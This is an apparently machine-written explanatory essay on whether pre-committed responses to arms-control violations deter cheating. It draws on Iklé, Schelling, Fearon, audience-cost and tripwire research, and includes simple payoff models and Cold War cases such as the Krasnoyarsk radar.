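# Pre-committed responses to arms-control violations and their effect on deterrence

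## What follows once a violation is detected

A pre-committed response to an arms-control violation is a reaction that a state announces or arranges before anyone has broken the agreement, and that it would find damaging or difficult to withhold afterwards. Examples include a law that orders sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device, and a public promise to build a banned missile if the other side builds one. Governments make such commitments hoping to deter other states from cheating, but strategists have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether this works. Nearly all the evidence comes from agreements on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, though the same question now arises for proposed treaties to limit the development of artificial intelligence, none of which yet binds the leading states.

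### Agreements, verification and deterrence

Arms control is broader than disarmament. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a definition that covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. An arms-control agreement turns some of that cooperation into written obligations, such as a ban on weapons tests or a limit on the number of launchers. A violation is an act that the agreement forbids, committed by a party bound by it. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, for example, they did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise never to acquire such weapons, because neither had joined it.

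Verification means checking whether the parties keep their obligations, by satellite, seismograph, data exchange or on-site inspection. According to Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms Inspection*, inspection detects violations, deters them because a would-be violator fears detection and possible reprisal, and reassures each party that the others are complying. Chayes (2006) still called reassurance and deterrence critical. According to an American report, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), inspections deter evasion both by raising the chance of detection and by changing what evasion is worth to the evader, for instance by forcing him to work more slowly or on a smaller scale.

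According to an essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), deterrence requires that one side appear able to hit back effectively in more or less defined circumstances, that the other side understand that it can and might do so, and that the other side then conclude that the risks and costs of acting outweigh the gains. Deterrence by punishment threatens to impose costs, while deterrence by denial reduces the expected gains by making the act unlikely to succeed. In arms control, a threat of sanctions is a form of deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial includes an inspection system that would expose a secret weapon long before it was ready, or a defence that would make the weapon useless.

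According to a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some people would add a third kind of deterrence, deterrence by detection, which is the idea that a state will hold back if it knows that others are watching. A version of this idea is old in arms control, and the United States spent heavily on it around 1960. Finkelstein writes that the largest American research investment in the field was Project Vela, a Defense Department programme to find ways of detecting nuclear tests, with a budget of $60 million in one year.

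### Iklé's question

Fred Charles Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate had neglected what happens after a violation is detected. His research memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) starts from the proposition that the risk of detection will deter a potential violator only if he also fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

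*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reproduces Iklé's argument that a violator cares whether he comes out ahead once the political and military consequences of detection have played out. He may therefore go ahead even when he expects inspectors to catch him, provided he thinks he can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He can discourage a response by making it look too dangerous to the governments that would have to carry it out, circumvent it by splitting the coalition against him or finding other suppliers, or absorb it by living with the penalty. Iklé concluded that governments should study how a violator might escape the penalty as closely as they studied how he might escape detection.

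A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, fits this argument well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the two superpowers to place early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. When they signed, a violation of this rule seemed very unlikely because nobody could expect to hide a large radar. The Soviet Union built one anyway, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the United States found it in 1983. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four cases of violation, concludes that Soviet leaders went ahead despite the likelihood of detection because they expected a response they could accept. But two American administrations insisted on complete dismantlement, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy the radar. If the study is right about Soviet expectations, the United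 States had the resolve all along, but it did not deter Moscow, which learned of it only after building the radar.

### Opinion, sanctions, restoration, punishment

Iklé examined the reactions a violator might face and was especially doubtful about world opinion. A public outcry does not quickly produce political or military changes that hurt the violator, and he thought opinion was weak largely because people soon forget. Public opinion also depends on evidence that people will accept as authoritative and impartial.

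Before any of these difficulties arises, the government that detects a violation may conceal it. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a later study of declassified American documents, finds that US leaders sometimes obscured violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime when they believed that a state's nuclear progress was irreversible and that news of it would lead other states to stop complying. In other cases they shared what they knew, to reassure other governments and organise punishment. The public may therefore hear least about the most advanced violations. Even publicised violations may get little attention. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, writes that American advocates of New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, defended it energetically during the Senate's deliberations but were silent after Russia violated it. Dodge is sceptical of such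 treaties, but the behaviour she describes is close to what Iklé predicted.

Iklé thought somewhat better of political and economic sanctions. He expected them to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, who are the harder problem. He also expected the injured state to tire of them, because a violation is an accomplished fact by the time it comes to light, and the injured government usually has other business with the violator that seems more promising than punishment. International organisations might help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé judged that such sanctions were unlikely to last without military measures alongside them.

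Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement, as when one side secretly breaks a test ban and the other resumes testing. Such a response is proportionate and easy to defend in public, but Iklé thought it would deter very little. The violator expects to gain an advantage if the injured side fails to notice or cannot bring itself to act, and otherwise to end up where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé summarized this outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Better inspection does not remove the problem, because even a small chance of gaining an advantage makes a violation worth trying if failure would leave the violator no worse off.

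The prospect of a response that only restores the military balance should still deter a state from an evasion that is expensive and only marginally useful, because a secret programme costs money and hiding it costs more. A state that values the treaty for its own sake also loses something when the treaty collapses. However, restoring the balance takes time, and the violator keeps its lead until the other side has caught up.

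Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if he had complied. Iklé had in mind an arms build-up, not air strikes. He argued that a serious violation should change how the injured states see the violator, because it removes their doubts about his intentions. They should then abandon negotiated restraint as the basis of the competition and spend heavily on forces to deter the aggression they now expect. A state considering a violation would have to weigh its short-term gain against the possibility of losing the arms race that followed. Iklé thought this reaction was the most likely to deter violations.

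The threat of punishment is weak because carrying it out also burdens the states that make it. He wrote that states wanting to prevent violations must show beforehand an "evident determination to make a double sacrifice" by accepting a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a sharper military competition. He expected the doves in any Western debate to resist military measures because they would raise the risk of nuclear war. A violator who follows that debate has good reason to doubt that the punishment will come. Punitive measures would therefore deter a good deal if violators believed in them, but it is easier to believe in restorative measures, which are fairly credible and deter little.

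The pair only roughly matches punishment and denial. A restorative response comes closest to denial, because it takes away the advantage the violation was meant to bring, though only after the fact. When the United States accused Russia of testing a missile prohibited by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, an article in the National Interest (2014) similarly recommended a proportionate response that would help deny Russia any benefit. It warned against retaliating by leaving arms-control treaties.

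### Forty years later

Iklé wrote about a single prospective measure, a nuclear test ban, and chiefly about one prospective violator. By 2001, when Roberts revisited his question, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, and several states had broken them. Roberts lists nine changes since Iklé wrote, some of which ought to have strengthened the reactions Iklé described.

Sanctions gained the most, because treaties now came with standing bodies to hear complaints, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and governments could impose penalties jointly instead of relying on acting alone. Governments had also learned to target sanctions more narrowly, for instance at companies engaged in illicit weapons work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in moving Pyongyang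 towards the decisions Washington wanted. Military force had also become a possible response. Iklé assumed two superpowers able to destroy each other, which ruled out a punitive attack. That assumption no longer held in the same way against Iraq or North Korea in 2001, and Roberts listed pre-emptive strikes as a possible measure where a violation also posed an imminent threat to peace.

Restoration, however, had become impossible in some fields. The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and did not want to rebuild them in response to Russia's continued programme. A state in that position has to respond with defences, conventional forces or some other kind of penalty.

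Evidence had become harder to agree on. A nuclear test is unambiguous, but biological research for defence, which the treaties permit, can look very much like research for attack. Allies had also come to trust American claims less after several disputed accusations, including the "Yellow Rain" charge of the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds the fair point that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to sanctions.

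The spread of treaties with many members did the most to weaken responses to violations. The United States was clearly the injured party when the Soviet Union cheated on a bilateral agreement, but most NPT members face little or no threat when North Korea cheats. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took only a limited political interest in North Korea, and that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq. The United Nations Security Council was supposed to act as the last resort. Its members were unanimous on Iraq at first, but by early 1998 Baghdad had divided them enough to rule out military action.

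Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally while the problem itself "has changed hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Later evidence alters one of his two main examples, Iraq, whose weapons programmes he treated as an established and continuing fact. Koch and colleagues report that after the 2003 invasion the coalition found that virtually all of the prohibited weapons and equipment were already gone, and that most of the undeclared stocks had gone soon after the first Gulf War. Iraq had certainly broken its obligations to declare what it had and to admit inspectors, but enforcement had achieved more than outsiders could see. Events in North Korea support Roberts's conclusion. The country withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

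Koch and colleagues are, if anything, more pessimistic than Roberts. They think that deterring a determined violator may be nearly impossible, because in three of their four cases the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. They concede that their sample is biased toward this finding because it includes only violations. They still advise working out the most likely violations, and the responses to them, before an agreement takes effect. They note that governments may not want others to know they are preparing for cheating, but that this knowledge is what would deter it. Iklé's demand for an evident determination supports the same advice, since a potential violator can consider only what he can see or guess before he acts.

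### What makes a response pre-committed

Many states have plans for responding to a violation, but most of those plans are not binding. A pre-committed response has four parts, and a declaration that lacks any one of them is a weaker commitment.

The trigger, the event that sets off the response, has to be specific enough for the potential violator and everyone else to tell whether it has happened. "Any explosive nuclear test" meets this standard, but "behaviour contrary to the spirit of the agreement" is too vague.

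The response is the action the state will take, specified in enough detail that people could later tell whether the state took it. It may be restorative or punitive in Iklé's sense, and it may deter by punishment or by denial.

After a violation is detected, someone must decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response should begin. This may be a president, a legislature, an international body or a military commander, and sometimes the decision is only whether to stop a process that has already started. Automaticity is the degree to which the response follows from the trigger without a new political decision. Almost no real arrangement is fully automatic, because someone must still establish that the trigger has occurred.

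The last part of a commitment is what the government would lose by not responding. If it would lose nothing, it has only forecast what it expects to do, and the violator learns very little from it. The government may damage its reputation, or, to avoid responding, it may have to break its own law, win a vote that it could lose, or pull back troops in public view.

States have built such commitments in at least five forms.

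| Form | What exists beforehand | Who decides after the violation | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threat | A leader names the act and the answer | The same leader | Lost reputation at home and abroad |
| National law | A statute orders penalties for a listed act | The official who makes the finding, or who may waive the penalty | Breaking the law or defending a waiver |
| Treaty clause | The parties agree that a breach ends a stated benefit | The parties or the treaty's governing body | Disregarding the treaty's own terms |
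| Security Council default | A resolution brings penalties back unless the Council votes to keep them off | The state that starts the procedure | Winning a new vote to stop it |
| Forces kept ready | Troops or weapons stand in position | The government or its commander | A visible retreat |

A single arrangement can combine several of these forms. The "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran, for example, rested on a Security Council resolution that gave effect to a separately negotiated agreement. Forces kept ready differ from the other forms because they don't require a stated commitment. They make a response quick and easy to begin, but the violator has to guess what would trigger it unless the government has also said so.

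### Four cases at the edge

Treaty law already gives states a right to respond to a breach, and Esgain points out in *The Rationale of Treaty Law and Treaty Negotiations* that the general rules on enforcing and ending treaties apply to arms-control agreements as much as to other political treaties. The central rule, Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may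 suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. This condition suits disarmament treaties because one state's secret weapons can defeat the treaty's purpose for every party.

Article 60 therefore supplies a trigger, a response and someone to decide, but it lacks the fourth part, a penalty for not responding. The injured state may suspend the treaty or do nothing. The nearest thing to a penalty is in Article 45 of the same Convention, under which a state can lose the right to suspend if, knowing the facts, it behaves as though it accepts that the treaty remains in force. A formal protest will usually prevent this. Suspension is thus optional, and restorative at best, since it only frees the injured state from its own obligations. It becomes part of a pre-committed response when a government declares beforehand that it will suspend. The declaration creates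 the commitment, while Article 60 makes the promised act lawful.

Withdrawal for "supreme interests" is even further from being a pre-committed response. The NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice, and the ABM Treaty on six, if the party decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The events need not include a violation, and the party does not have to leave if they occur. A violator can also withdraw, as North Korea did from the NPT in 2003 after the United States had learned of its secret enrichment programme.

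Referral to the Security Council is partly a pre-committed response, because some agreements require it. Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, the agency's governing board must report non-compliance to the Council. Any action the Council then takes requires a new decision, which any of its five permanent members can veto. In 1992 those five declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace, a phrase that Roberts reads as code for justifying the use of force. Six years later India and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT, tested nuclear weapons, contrary to the aims of that declaration. The five agreed on what restraint they would like to see, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. The duty to refer therefore guarantees only a discussion, and it would be a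 stronger commitment if the Council had adopted the penalties in advance.

A warning of "serious consequences", the phrase in the Security Council's Resolution 1441 on Iraq in 2002, has the opposite gap. The act that would trigger the consequences can be quite specific, but the consequences themselves are unspecified. That weakens the fourth part too, because a government that has promised something serious can do something modest and say that it kept its word. The phrase on its own therefore does not qualify. The threatened government, however, will also consider the circumstances. If an army is assembling on its border when the warning arrives, it will infer the consequences from the army and judge the commitment mostly on that basis.

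## When a response declared in advance is believed

By the time a government discovers a violation, the forbidden weapon already exists. A serious response will cost money, may destroy what is left of the treaty and could start a dangerous quarrel. If the government considers only the future consequences of its response, it may do better to protest and let the matter drop. The other side can work this out in advance and may then cheat, expecting nothing worse than a protest.

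The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A government that wanted to build the banned missile anyway loses little by responding. If a violation is discovered before it is complete, as with an unfinished radar, a response can still prevent its completion. A government with many other treaties may punish one violator to deter violations of the others. In these situations, a potential violator should expect a response even without a declaration. A declaration matters most when the injured state would lose a lot by responding, the violation is complete, and the state has few other treaties to protect.

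Game theorists describe the weakness of such a threat with the concept of subgame perfection, which the German economist Reinhard Selten developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A plan is subgame perfect if each part of it would be the best choice when the time came to carry it out, including parts that are never needed if the plan succeeds. Suppose that letting a violation pass would leave the injured state 6 units worse off, and responding would leave it 8 units worse off. The state will let the violation pass, so its threat to respond is not subgame perfect, and a violator who knows these numbers will ignore the threat.

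*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, proposes a remedy in which the threatening side gives up its own freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an attacker who sees the fire knows that it will fight. A government can rarely rule out inaction completely, but it can make inaction more damaging to itself. If doing nothing would also lose it 3 units in votes or reputation, letting the violation pass now means a loss of 9 and responding still means a loss of 8, so it will respond. The government has worsened its own position after a violation to make the violation less likely. For this to work, the other side has to see the commitment beforehand, and the government must be unable to undo it quietly.

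### A numerical model

The potential violator's decision needs four numbers, all measured against the value of complying, which is zero. He gains G if nobody detects the violation or nobody answers it, and loses L if the injured state answers. The chance of detection is p, and r is the chance, as he judges it, that a response follows detection. He therefore meets a response with probability pr, and the violation is worth

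(1 − pr)G − prL = G − pr(G + L).

Violating pays unless pr exceeds G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 15 the threshold is 0.4.

| Situation | L | p | r | Value of violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response left to discretion | 15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +4 |
| Pre-committed response | 15 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Perfect detection, response left to discretion | 15 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Much heavier penalty, half as likely | 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +4 |
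| Pre-committed response that only restores the balance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +4.6 |

In this example, the commitment turns a profitable violation into a losing one. With a detection probability of 0.6, the probability of a response, r, has to exceed two-thirds to deter the violator. Without the commitment, even perfect inspection would only make the violator indifferent, which fits Iklé's argument that detection does not deter unless the violator fears the reaction. But commitment cannot make up for very poor inspection, because if the detection probability, p, is below 0.4, the violation is worth attempting even when a response to detection is certain.

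A heavier penalty can substitute for a more certain one only if r does not fall too far. If r stayed at 0.4, a penalty of about 32 would be enough, but r would probably fall, because heavy penalties usually do more harm to whoever imposes them. Raising L from 15 to 40 would still not deter a violator who then thought the response half as likely.

When L is zero, as with a purely restorative response, the violation still has positive value unless detection and response are both certain. But a secret programme that costs 5 units would lower the value in the last row from +4.6 to −0.4.

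The numbers are invented, and governments do not know the real values with any precision. The model also leaves out false alarms and treats p and r as independent, although weak evidence lowers both. Its most useful feature is that r is the violator's own estimate, which may be too low, as Moscow's apparently was over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to raise that estimate. A leader ties hands by creating costs he will suffer later if he fails to follow through, and sinks costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. Adding 3 units to the cost of inaction, as in the earlier example, ties hands. If the same government had instead spent those 3 units on a mobilisation, it would have lost them whatever it did next. Letting the violation pass would cost 9 and responding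 11, so it would still prefer inaction. Sinking costs works only by giving information. A government that did not intend to respond would be unwilling to waste the money, so the expense suggests that it cares more than its opponent had assumed.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which a government can partly recover by carrying out its threat. In his experiments, all four kinds of signal made threats more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Keeping a missile production line ready might be an arms-control example of a reducible cost, since the spending is useful only if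 the government goes on to build the missiles.

A public promise, a law or troops in an exposed position can all make it harder for a government to ignore a violation of an arms-control treaty. If it breaks a promise to respond, its reputation abroad suffers because other treaty partners may conclude that it would ignore their violations too. The government will say that the cases differ, and the harm is smaller if those partners agree.

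International institutions might work through commitment or signalling. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat the two as alternatives. A state that admits intrusive inspectors when it joins a treaty signals its intentions by accepting an immediate burden. If it also agrees that a finding of violation will end a valuable benefit, it gives itself a reason to comply later.

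### Voters and empty threats

Most research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the political penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon set out the theory in 1994, and Tomz provided the first direct evidence in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In survey experiments, he asked Americans to imagine that one country had attacked its neighbour. In some versions the president threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing, and in others he stayed out from the beginning. Participants judged the president more harshly after the empty threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions, grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. It was also larger when participants read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting.

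This establishes that audience costs exist, but a leader who carries out a threat may lose support too. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that Tomz did not compare the support lost by backing down with the support lost by going to war. The paper makes this comparison using two large survey experiments, which measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The objection has less force when the declared response is a sanction or a new missile, because neither is likely to lose a president as much support as a war would. Audience costs may therefore add more credibility to modest threats than to the military ones that the researchers mostly studied.

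Researchers also disagree about why people punish empty threats. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people care about their country's or leader's international reputation. If that is the reason, Americans should be indifferent when a foreign leader backs down. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports an experiment that gave some Americans a story about their own president and others the same story about a named foreign leader. Both groups disapproved of the empty threat. They may dislike people who fail to do what they said, or they may dislike threats, in which case a leader loses support by making the threat and can regain some by dropping it.

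The content of the policy also matters. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) used the example of a trade agreement to test whether people care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. People who already held firm views on trade reacted little to news that a policy would break an agreement, while others reacted more. A government that promises sanctions against a violator should therefore expect citizens who opposed the sanctions all along to punish it little for backing down.

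Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in real crises have found few. In a 2011 article, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 and concluded that leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they consider them imprudent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured restraint punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People cared about national honour, but largely regardless of whether the leader had threatened anything. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not see democratic politics in the way the theory requires. The following year, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

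The theory predicts part of this gap in the record. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one, so the punishment should be rare in the historical record even if leaders fear it strongly. His argument does not explain the finding about authoritarian governments. If an opponent does not believe that voters will punish the leader, the mechanism does not change r, however angry the voters would have been.

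### What the White House noticed

During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice threatened to end Western access to West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany where American, British and French troops were stationed. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) collected more than 18,000 documents to find out which Soviet signals had worried the White House.

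Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department documents for private Soviet statements, 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases for public ones, and 3,726 White House papers for American assessments. People classified a sample of passages by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force, and a statistical model trained on that sample classified the rest. Katagiri and Min also collected 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, 81 of which involved halting or detaining military convoys and transports. They then examined, week by week, whether more White House papers expressed alarm when each kind of signal increased.

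Actions had the largest effect. Each additional hostile act was associated with an increase of 4.6 to 16.5 percent over the average number of documents expressing alarm, depending on the model and the time allowed. For a private threat by a senior official, the range was 2.1 to 8.4 percent. The effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. Under costly-signalling theory, private statements should have had the least effect, because a leader can drop them without embarrassment. Katagiri and Min argue that public threats had less effect because public statements address many audiences at once, and the White House received so many that it could not easily tell which were meant for it.

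Even a dramatic public signal can be misread. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The Berlin study is a weak test of audience costs, however. The threats came from a dictator, who had less to fear from voters than a president would. In November 1958, Khrushchev had also given the West six months to leave Berlin, then withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May, so the White House had reason to discount his public statements. The study measures concern in official documents, which is related to credibility but not the same. The results do support explaining to a potential violator in private exactly what a public declaration means, and backing the declaration with preparations he can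 see.

### Soldiers as a tripwire

Schelling's best-known example of such a preparation was the Western garrison in Berlin. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he asked what 7,000 American troops could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it impossible for Washington to let the conflict end there. A tripwire force in this sense is too small to stop or seriously slow an attack, but it deters by making a larger war likely. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the idea and predicts that even a small force commits the defender to respond, because nationalism, which is universal, drives the public reaction.

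Reiter and Poast (2021) reject this view in *The Truth About Tripwires*, arguing that deaths do not reliably compel a government to fight. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the Atlantic and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Archives opened since Schelling wrote show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin that the garrison could have deterred, which weakens his Berlin example. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the American government also took steps to make the deaths of its soldiers there less likely, because it did not want such deaths to drag it into war.

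They also argue that an attacker who expects intervention may still hope to finish before it arrives. He can then defend what he has taken, and the losses and expense of retaking it may discourage the defender. A state that cheats on an arms-control agreement can hope for the same if it expects to have a working weapon before anyone can organise a response.

Korea is the main evidence for this argument. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim told him there were as many as 20,000, along with about 60,000 South Korean troops. Stalin declined, partly for that reason. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, and in April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion but insisted that it be quick. Reiter and Poast conclude that the American troops deterred Stalin only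 while there were enough of them to affect the fighting.

The comparison is suggestive, but other things had changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Reiter and Poast accept that the troop reduction alone has not been shown to be necessary and sufficient for the invasion. They are more persuasive in rejecting a rival explanation, that Secretary of State Dean Acheson invited the attack in January 1950 by leaving South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed his speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin still worried about intervention. He thought the Americans might well respond and hoped to win before they could, which makes it harder to blame the failure of deterrence on low credibility alone.

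Surveys have directly tested the effect on the American public. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave described their first results in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They showed 1,200 participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 characteristics, including the number of American troops in the victim's territory.

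| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervention, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present | No troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | No troops | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| Intervention would probably fail | Almost certain success | about −15 |
| More than 10,000 US military casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

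The attackers in these scenarios had not yet struck the American troops, so the experiment tested only whether the troops' presence mattered. A working paper by the same researchers, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), added attacks and again found only a modest increase in support for escalation, which seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern about reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023) concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. A commitment that relies on public fury is much less automatic than Schelling supposed, although survey participants have not watched soldiers' funerals on television, and a president may act without waiting for the polls.

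Stationing forces abroad may still deter. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American capabilities was stationed on an ally's territory, and weaker when a larger share was nearby but outside it. They attribute part of the difference to what a lasting presence communicates about American priorities. Local forces also change the military balance, so the finding is compatible with Reiter and Poast's account and does not show whether a token force would be enough to deter.

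### Punishment over many years

The numerical model treats a violation as a single gamble, but treaty partners deal with one another year after year. The injured state can therefore withdraw future cooperation, which gives it another way to make its threat credible. Suppose each state receives 3 units a year when both comply and 1 when both arm. If only one arms, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each promises to comply until the other violates, and then to arm forever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

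Whether a declared response deters a state from violating an agreement depends on how much the state values future benefits. Let δ be the value it places on next year's benefits as a fraction of this year's. Compliance brings 3 units every year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A violation brings 5 units this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. If detection takes two years, the state gets 5 units in each of those years, and δ has to be at least about 0.71. Slow detection therefore weakens deterrence even when detection is certain.

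The threat to arm forever is subgame perfect, because neither state can gain by disarming alone while the other arms. But this harshest punishment is in one respect the least believable, because both states would gain by abandoning it together. After a violation each state receives 1 unit a year when it could receive 3, and either can propose to forget the violation and start again. If a state expects to reconcile after one year of arming, it expects 5 units and then 1 from violating, compared with 3 and then 3 from complying. It gains 2 units this year and loses 2 the next, so it cheats if it values next year even slightly less than this one.

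The injured state can reduce this temptation by choosing a punishment that it would not want to end early. For example, the violator might have to return to compliance first, while the injured state keeps its new forces for a year. In that year the violator receives 0 and the injured state 5, so the injured state has no reason to forgive sooner. The violator accepts one bad year because doing so restores the treaty. With these payoffs, the arrangement deters violation if δ is at least two-thirds. In practice, the violator would dismantle the forbidden weapons and admit extra inspectors before the injured state gave up anything it had built in response.

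Uncertainty is another reason to limit punishment. George Downs and David Rocke argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), a paper chiefly about trade agreements, that leaders cannot predict how hard domestic groups will press them to break the rules. If the penalty is too light, leaders will give in routinely, but if it is meant to stop every breach, a government under extraordinary pressure may still break the agreement and both sides will then suffer a long breakdown. Downs and Rocke therefore favoured a penalty high enough to discourage ordinary breaches but low enough to let cooperation survive exceptional ones.

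This reasoning suits arms-control violations whose harm a state's partners can tolerate and later reverse, such as exceeding a limit on armoured vehicles for a few months, better than it suits the secret acquisition of a nuclear weapon. A secret nuclear weapon may change the military position permanently, and neighbouring states will not accept even an occasional breach of that kind for the sake of a durable treaty.

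### Cheating or failing to comply

In all these models, violators weigh the expected gains and consequences of cheating. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought such violators were uncommon. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most non-compliance comes from vague wording, a government's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and rarely effective. They recommended reporting requirements, technical help, procedures for settling disputes and persistent discussion, an approach scholars call managerial.

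The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States and Russia to destroy their declared stockpiles by April 2012, and both missed the deadline. The work was expensive and technically difficult, and in the United States it also faced local objections and environmental rules. In 2017 Russia announced that it had finished, and the United States did so in 2023. A threat of automatic punishment would have done little to speed up the construction of disposal plants, and might have persuaded one of the two countries to leave the treaty.

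Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered the managerial school in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. States may comply because the agreements they sign require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they usually also increase the gain from cheating and so need stronger enforcement.

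In the numerical model, with L at 15, a cheat who would gain 10 units from violating an agreement is deterred only if the combined probability of detection and response is above 0.4. If a deeper agreement raises his gain to 30, the required probability rises to 0.67. Inspectors who detect 60 percent of violations could not then deter him even if a response were certain. A long record of compliance with the first agreement would therefore be very little evidence of whether he would comply with the second.

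The managerial school is probably right about most instances of non-compliance, since missed deadlines and incomplete reports are far more common than secret weapons programmes. But the enforcement argument is stronger for deliberate violations, which account for most of the danger in arms control. The Soviet Union deliberately built the Krasnoyarsk radar away from its border, in violation of its commitments, and technical assistance would not have changed that decision. An injured government often cannot tell at first whether the other state is cheating or has fallen behind, and if it has promised to punish every breach, it will have to treat the two alike.

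## Choosing the act that triggers the response

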